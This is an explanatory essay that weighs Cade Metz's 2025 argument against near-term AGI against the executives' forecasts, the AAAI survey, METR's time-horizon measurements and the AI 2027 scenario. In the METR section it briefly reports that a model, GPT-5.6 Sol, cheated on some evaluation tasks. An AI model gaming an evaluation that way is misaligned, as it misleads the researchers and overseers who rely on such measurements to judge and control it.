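# Cade Metz's 2025 argument that artificial general intelligence is not near

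## The article and the predictions it answered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the whole range of mental tasks. By early 2025 the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that it might be only a year or a few years away, a view often called "short timelines". In May 2025 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, published an explanatory article arguing that AGI was unlikely to come soon, despite these predictions. This account of his article is second-hand, based on the summary and extracts in *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, a post on the technology news and discussion site Slashdot.

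Metz joined the *Times* in 2017 and had been a senior staff writer at *Wired* and US editor of *The Register*, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*. His book *Genius Makers* (2021) is a history of deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's systems, told through the researchers who developed it and the companies that hired them. According to SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz*, a promotional biography, he predicted in 2017 that neural networks and powerful chips would set off an AI revolution, and in 2026 the *Times* gave him a new AI beat on its Science desk.

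### What the terms mean

Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it, and the proposed definitions differ enough to affect predictions of when it will arrive. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as TIME reported in January 2025. That definition leaves out anything people do not pay for. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), called AGI "a weakly defined term" on his blog and offered a looser definition, a system "that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", though not necessarily all fields. TIME also described a financial definition reportedly included in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer. Under that definition, AGI arrives when a system can generate the maximum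 profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then about $100 billion. A system could meet Altman's definition without being able to generate close to that amount.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and it could work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be far more capable than an ordinary person, and it edges towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

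The systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often many billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts using data. Nobody writes its rules by hand. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further on tasks and feedback.

In the prediction stage, called pretraining, developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the weights slightly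 to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process on more text, through trillions of tokens. The finished network writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

A network fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. One method shifts the weights towards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Another is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that companies had mainly enlarged pretraining until 2024, when reinforcement learning became another focus of their spending. He said it brought large gains in mathematics, coding competitions and similar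 reasoning. OpenAI had released its first model of this type, o1-preview, only in September 2024, so the technique was still new when Metz wrote.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more weights. Amodei illustrated the pattern with invented round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending buys the same number of percentage points. Altman put the same relationship more generally in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In symbols,

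I ≈ k · log R

where R is the resources, I the intelligence and k a constant. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would then bring the same improvement as going from $1 million to $10 million, at a thousand times the price. The formula is a rule of thumb, since intelligence has no unit. What researchers have actually measured is narrower: the prediction penalty described above falls smoothly as training grows, and scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems) tend to rise with it. Spending is also not the only thing that moves. Better methods and designs lower the cost of reaching a given score, by a factor that Amodei guessed was about four a year.

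### What the executives had predicted

On 9 February 2025, in a post titled *Three Observations*, Altman wrote, "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view." The sentence was often quoted as an example of the industry's optimism, but it gives no date, and "start to point to" is a weak claim. He had gone further in a post in early January, saying he was "now confident we know how to build AGI", though he added "as we have traditionally understood it". He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence. At about the same time, he told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by TIME, that AGI would "probably get developed during" Donald Trump's term, which ends in late January 2029. In the same interview, he complained that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

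Altman also tried to lower expectations that exceeded his own. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 20 January 2025 that he was trying to quell viral rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI in private. A month earlier, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", a remark that also appears in TIME. By May 2025, then, Altman's position was that AGI would probably come within four years, by methods OpenAI already had, and that the world would at first go on much as before. In June, a month after Metz's article, Altman went further and wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected 2026 to bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and thought 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world.

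Amodei's best-known line, that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Fast Company (2024) covered that October. The same sentence says "there are also ways it could take much longer", so 2026 was the earliest date in a wide range. Quotations tend to omit this hedge. Barfield (2025) left it out of *Startups and academics clash*, a March 2025 report on the dispute for the news agency AFP, which set the line beside Altman's "coming into view". The report also presented the line as a forecast of AGI, a term Amodei had avoided.

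However, the shortened version was close to what Amodei had come to believe. Three months after the essay, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Because this forecast gives the years he thought most likely, it is a much better test of his judgement than the more famous line. He restated his view in January 2026 in another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported his view that powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away, which would make 2027 the earliest date.

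Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, gave the earliest dates and the fewest qualifications. In March 2024 he posted on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined (Inquirer, *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025*, 2024). The following month he spoke to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) took his forecast in that interview to mean the end of 2025. Asked directly about AGI, Musk gave a slightly wider range. If AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", he said, "I think it's probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk*, 2024). That definition demands far more than matching human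 ability, which makes his forecast even more aggressive.

In October 2024, at an investment summit in Riyadh, Musk predicted AI that could do anything a human can do "within the next year or two", as Fortune (2024) paraphrased him. Early in 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that something smarter than the smartest human would come "by maybe next year or a couple years". That wording comes from Muskwiki, an online compilation of his views, and is less reliable than the rest. If it is accurate, Musk had in about a year moved his date for AI smarter than any single human from 2025 to 2026 or later, but had barely changed his 2029 date for AI smarter than all humans combined.

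### Three claims that are easily run together

Someone who writes a headline such as "AGI is coming by 2027" must believe that AGI is possible and that it will arrive by then. Usually they also believe that current methods will reach it, meaning neural networks of roughly the present kind, made larger and trained further.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. A scientist may be sure that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does, yet believe that language models will never lead to such a machine. Another may expect them to lead to one, but not until 2045. And if artificial general intelligence arrived on the predicted date through a newly invented method, that would not show that current methods could have produced it.

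The executives' statements address different questions. Altman's "we know how to build AGI" is about methods, and only his Bloomberg remark is about time. Amodei noted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that many people doubt powerful AI will come soon, while only some doubt it will come at all. He also hedged on methods, writing that the system would likely resemble today's language models but might have a different architecture or be trained differently. Musk's forecasts are almost entirely about the year AGI will arrive.

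### The article's thesis and its sources

Metz mainly disputed the claim about methods, and his doubt about dates followed from that. In the extracts on Slashdot, he reports that many scientists think nobody will reach AGI without a new idea, something beyond neural networks that "merely find patterns in data". Metz himself writes that the idea "could arrive tomorrow" but that the industry "would need years to develop it". He also judges that some technologists' speculations "are getting ahead of reality" and that claims of AGI's imminent arrival rest on "statistical extrapolations — and wishful thinking". He adds that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion" because scientists cannot agree on what human intelligence is. He argues that the present technology is probably insufficient and that nobody can know how long the missing idea will take, so confidence in an early date has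 no good basis. He does not claim in these extracts that AGI is impossible.

Slashdot's summary names only one of the forecasters, Altman. On the sceptical side it names three people and one professional body. Nick Frosst, a former Google researcher and a founder of Cohere, a start-up that builds language models, told Metz that the technology now being built "is not sufficient to get there". His doubts carry some extra weight because his company sells that technology, though doubting AGI is also a comfortable position for a firm that sells language models as business tools and does not promise AGI. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, warned against "magical thinking" about systems he called "very impressive gadgets". Matteo Pasquinelli, who teaches philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, said that AI depends on a continuing supply of human ideas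 and experience.

Metz cited a recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society about 40 years old, in which more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. The survey is his closest evidence of what the field as a whole believed, since Frosst, Pinker and Pasquinelli gave only their own views, and of the three only Frosst builds AI systems for a living.

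## The case that AGI is not near

In the excerpt published on Slashdot, Metz argues that today's methods are not enough to reach AGI and that a new idea is needed. He argues that nobody can predict when that idea will come, and that it would then take years to develop.

Let T be the number of years until AGI, W the wait for the missing idea and D the time needed to develop it. Then

T = W + D

Metz grants that the idea he thinks AGI needs "could arrive tomorrow", so the wait for it may be close to zero, and not knowing how long the wait will be doesn't show that AGI is far off. His conclusion therefore rests on the time needed to develop the idea, which matters only if current methods are insufficient. "Years" of development is also too vague to rule out Altman's forecast of AGI during Trump's term. About three years and eight months of the term remained when the article was published, so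 an idea that came in the summer of 2025 and took three years to develop would still have proved Altman right. The argument would be stronger if it added that ideas this big are rare, which makes a short wait improbable. That premise seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about the history of science and gives no date for AGI.

### Predicting the next word

Frosst told Metz that current systems "take in words and predict the next most likely word", which he considers very different from what people do. In July 2024 remarks that Buteau collected in *Lessons from Nick Frosst*, he had already said that large language models contain no magic beyond their training data, and that he saw no reason to believe scaling up the same approach would lead to AGI. BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous* reports that he repeated the point about scaling on the podcast 20VC, where he also criticised Altman for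 hyping the technology.

In pretraining, a model gets the lowest penalty by matching what people would write next. Pretraining does not reward it for being right where people are usually wrong, or for knowing things that people rarely write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass. More data and computing power bring the model closer to matching human text, but they do not change that goal.

The main reply is that a training task does not determine what a model learns in order to do it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published two months before Metz's article, gives good evidence for this. The researchers gave a Claude model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the activity that represents particular concepts inside the network, they found that "rabbit"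 was already active before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

They then altered that activity to see whether it affected the writing. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the inserted word about 70% of the time. However, the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the method missed them or because the model does not always plan.

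One of the researchers gave a simpler example in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model should answer "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it has to predict that the following word starts with a vowel, so even training only on next-word prediction rewards looking ahead.

This is good evidence against the idea that a next-word predictor can think only one word ahead, but it does much less to answer doubts about AGI, since planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning a year of research. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

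The description was also becoming outdated. By 2025 developers were rewarding models for correct answers to checkable problems, and a model trained that way can do better than the text it first learned from. Frosst himself said in a Maclean's interview, *Can AI Do Good*, that the field had worked out more than next-word prediction. None of this refutes his more modest claim that nobody has given a good reason to expect AGI from scale alone.

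### Human work and the open world

Pasquinelli argues that a model's abilities come from people. He told Metz that "AI needs us" to keep producing, and that it needs "the originality of our ideas and our lives". On this view, a language model is a store of other people's work. If people stopped writing, discovering and arguing, it would have nothing new to learn from and would slowly become outdated.

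But needing other people's work does not make a system less than human. Scientists also learn nearly everything they know from others, and nobody concludes that they cannot think. Machines can also make their own training material in some areas, including the board game Go, which Metz used to make a different point.

AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the best human players at Go, had "a small, limited set of rules" to deal with, Metz wrote, whereas the real world "is bounded only by the laws of physics". The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows from each move, and every finished game has a winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times and getting a correct result for every game. A manager deciding whom to hire has no perfect simulator to practise in and no rule that settles whether the choice was right. The results may take years to show and will be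 mixed with the effects of other causes, and people may disagree about whether the decision was a good one.

The AAAI report (2025) makes a related case in its chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI with a body that acts in the world. It says that a system that passively takes in text or video typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter supports Metz on the difficulty, calling "coping with the realities of the world" the main challenge. But it gives no reason to think the difficulty is permanent, and says there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond.

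Metz goes too far when he argues that "modelling the entirety of the real world is well beyond today's machines", because it is well beyond people too. AGI only has to match human ability, and people get by with partial and often wrong models of the world.

The contrast with Go is more useful as a warning about extrapolation. Metz accepts that AI was improving steadily in mathematics and programming, but he points out that the tests cover only a small part of what people can do. A computer can also often check answers in those subjects, much as it can score a game of Go, so fast progress in them is weak evidence about work that a computer can't check. The same caution applies to AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026, although they count heavily against his remark that machines typically "repeat or enhance what they have seen before".

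Metz's examples of simple things that machines have not been shown to do, recognising irony and feeling empathy, are less convincing. Researchers can test whether a model recognises irony by giving it ironic passages and asking what the writer meant. No test of ability can settle whether a machine feels empathy, because that is a matter of inner experience, and AGI, defined by ability, does not require it.

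### Pinker's gadgets

Pinker doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He told Metz that a system better than humans in one way "will not necessarily be better in other ways", and that there is no such thing as an automatic solver of every problem. His essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written several years earlier, explains this view by describing intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each holding knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. Pinker argues that people who expect AGI to solve everything are confusing it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. In his view, a real system has to learn about a messy world one domain at a time and only as fast as events happen, so a faster computer would not shorten a three-year drug trial.

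Pinker defended this view in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog when he was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Pinker argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future therefore holds "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but said he could do without one. He described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson argued that almost anyone would call such an AI superintelligent, so whether it can be built is an engineering question. He left that question open, and allowed that one could consistently believe AI had so far made no progress toward it.

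Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's politics, and that speed helps less than it seems to. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose there are 2ⁿ candidate theories that take n bits to write down. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can only reach theories ten bits longer. Experiments would also still run at their usual pace.

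Aaronson replied in the comments that Pinker had changed the example, because the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories and is also faster. That seems right, though it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also commenting, sided with Pinker. He suggested that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 a thousandfold would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers.

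Most of this concerns superintelligence. Pinker's theory is a weaker argument against AGI that only matches people, because if human minds are collections of gadgets, then such a collection can cover the whole human range. Another commenter, Boaz Barak, proposed a more practical target that can be checked without a theory of general intelligence: a system that could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely.

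The remaining argument is that AGI will take a long time if engineers have to build each gadget separately. In his earlier essay, Pinker described each AI system as an "idiot savant" with little ability to tackle problems it was not set up to solve. That description fits more recent language models less well, because a single network, trained once on a wide range of text, can translate, write code and summarise a contract. Pinker conceded in 2022 that the abilities of such networks had refuted his intuitions. He also observed that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people were soon using it for both.

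### What the AAAI survey measured

The AAAI survey accompanied a report on 17 topics, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to AAAI, 475 people responded, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students. People at the companies building the largest models were therefore at most a small minority.

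The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the survey result Metz relied on, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The researchers behind the survey report also said that systems struggled to plan far ahead, could not keep learning after training, and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have.

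Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both present the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. That is probably a mistake, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. Neither Gizmodo nor The Decoder reports how many answered the AGI questions. If the share was between those two, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Those who answered the AGI questions may also differ from the other respondents, since people with strong views about AGI, for or against, are more likely to pick that theme. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the research group avoids this problem in its own surveys by assigning questions at random.

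More importantly, the question was about a method, not a date. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could consistently have answered "very unlikely". Surveys about dates support Metz more directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, machines that outperform people at every task) by 2047, far later than the executives' dates. But the estimate had been 2060 a year earlier, and the review notes that answers change substantially with the wording of the question. No one has a track record in predicting AGI, either.

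It is also unclear what counted as a "current approach". Training on checkable problems was new while the panel was at work, so some respondents may have had only larger pretraining runs in mind. Prominent researchers were criticizing scaling in particular. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in a report carried by Fortune (2025) that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive".

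Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, describes one such approach in Brodsky, *Beyond big models*, an article published by her employer, IBM. A language model proposes an answer, and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. This is in tension with Metz's argument that AGI depends on an idea that technologists "have not yet dreamed up". Symbolic AI is decades old, so if it is what current systems lack, researchers would need to make two existing ideas work together, which may be hard but is more predictable than waiting for a new one.

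The survey may also reflect outdated views of the technology. Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology".

### Dating a missing idea

Metz's claim that nobody can predict when the missing idea will come is easiest to defend for specific abilities, such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended. Henning argues in *Continual Learning* that researchers can extrapolate where performance has been rising along a clear curve, but that continual learning has no curve to extend because progress is still at zero. If so, nobody can justify a confident date for it, whether early or late.

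Some people who expect AGI soon agree that important abilities are missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has listed continual learning, better reasoning, planning that breaks a task into smaller ones, and "world models", a general grasp of how the physical world behaves. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* collects these remarks. Its author finds it hard to see what could justify Hassabis's confidence that such old problems will be solved so quickly, and suggests forecasting each ability separately, along with a fifth, generating creative ideas.

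That would probably lead to later dates. If each of the five had a 70% chance of arriving by a given year, and they were independent, the chance of having all five by then would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because a single advance could deliver several of them at once, which would make the true figure higher.

The development time, D, depends on what kind of idea is missing. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so that idea took about five years to become a widely used product. Reasoning models spread much faster because the technique could be added to existing language models and ran on the same chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Metz's "years" is a reasonable estimate for an idea that replaces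 today's neural networks, but it may be much too long for one that can be added to them.

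## The case that AGI could come within a few years

People can expect AGI soon without knowing which idea, if any, is missing, because they can argue from how fast AI is improving or from what people close to the work believe. In March 2025, two months before Metz's article, his *Times* colleagues Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, and Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist, argued that powerful AI was close. Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, on his podcast. Klein told listeners who doubted that AGI was coming, "I really think you need to question that", and spoke of its arrival in "a two- to three-year time frame".

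Both quotations appear in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a reply by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI in that time. He complained that Klein gave few reasons beyond the word of people in industry and government and a good experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that writes reports. Marcus argued that AI companies need investors to believe AGI is near, and that they have convinced many officials who are not technical experts. That is a good reason to give insiders' assurances less weight, though it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong.

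Marcus also listed abilities that he thought AGI needs and language models lack. AGI should reliably apply abstractions to unfamiliar cases, reason over them, keep track of individual things without inventing facts, and understand complex sentences. He had published the same list in 2001, and wrote that nobody had since found a principled solution to any of these problems. He expected researchers to solve some of them in two or three years and others later. He cited long multiplication as a test of the first ability. OpenAI's o1-mini still failed at it when the numbers had about 20 digits, although a system that had learned the general rule could multiply numbers of any length.

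Marcus's argument explains what is wrong with current models better than it predicts when AGI will arrive. People also invent facts and misapply rules, so a model whose errors became rare enough could match them without a principled solution to any of Marcus's problems. The date depends on how quickly models' performance is improving, and the best-known attempt to measure that came out in the same month as Klein's episode.

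### The time-horizon study

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a skilled person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data files, after working out the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

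METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

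P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.86, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks five times as long.

In the paper's revised version, the horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Across all the leading models, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

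If the horizon is now one hour, it has to double log₂ 167 times, or about 7.4 times, to reach a working month of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 52 months. Counting from March 2025 gives July 2029, close to the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. At four months per doubling, it takes about 30 months, which gives a date around September 2027. Disagreement about the doubling time alone can therefore change the date by nearly two years.

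The faster rate is a serious possibility. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's more recent time-horizon estimates are higher but much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains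 that only 5 of the 228 tasks then in use were that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

### Extrapolation and wishful thinking

Metz's phrase "statistical extrapolations" describes this method accurately, but extrapolating is not a mistake in itself. METR published its data and error bars, and found that neither a straight line nor a hyperbola fitted the data better than an exponential.

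The trend is also a partial answer to Metz's argument about the missing idea. Researchers had several new ideas between 2019 and 2025, including reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and the trend already includes their effects. Someone who extends it assumes that useful ideas will keep coming at about the usual rate, but doesn't have to name the next one. That assumption fails if AGI depends on an ability that METR's tasks don't test. Continual learning may be one, since a model can finish a self-contained task of several hours without remembering anything from the day before.

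"Wishful thinking" is a fairer charge against executives raising money than against METR, which studies these abilities partly because they could be dangerous. It also doesn't fit the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, discussed below, who want the industry to pause. But people can also be biased towards alarming conclusions.

### How far to trust the trend

The biggest weakness of the forecast is probably its choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, unlike the work in most jobs. Kwa and colleagues stress that their forecast is about software tasks, not AGI. They found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on others of the same length, although performance on both was improving at a similar rate. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched what the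 contractors' times would predict, so a one-month horizon means a month of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced employee might finish in a few days.

AI companies also train their models heavily on this kind of work. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models, and that most of them were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering. Solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

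METR's November 2026 update supports that warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

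The gap may be very large in ordinary work. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on AI's use inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that the gap was growing, and if that continues, no fixed delay will correct for it.

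Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of all tasks, but requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay the forecast only modestly. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but they have been doubling at almost the same rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, it reaches any given length about 2.3 doublings later, which is 16 months at the slower pace and nine at the faster.

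Near-perfect reliability is further away. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's chance of success halves at regular intervals as tasks get longer. If it halves with every additional hour of work, the model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. METR can't yet measure horizons at 99% reliability because it would need many more very short tasks.

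Errors in timing the human workers matter even less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady line on METR's chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

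The pace also may not last. *METR Time Horizons* expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly, but still held that the trend suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The other main argument for short timelines is that AI will speed up its own development. Better models help researchers build still better ones, so the trend steepens. Suppose the first doubling of a one-hour horizon takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a working month after about 38 months, compared with 52 if every doubling took seven months. If the pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months, which suggests the pattern would have to break before then.

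*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a month before Metz's article, turned this argument into a detailed story. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company and then the rest of AI research, and the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down.

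Much depends on how much faster coding speeds up research as a whole. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it four times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because experiments and decisions would take as long as before. AI would have to take over those parts too, including the choice of what to try next, to speed up research by much more, and METR's November results suggest that models are weakest at judgement.

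By late 2026 there was some direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Across all developers the figure was 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that if the acceleration compounds,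 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

A note added later to *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, while their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the possible dates stretch far into the future but can't be in the past. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 even for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than AGI.

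Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

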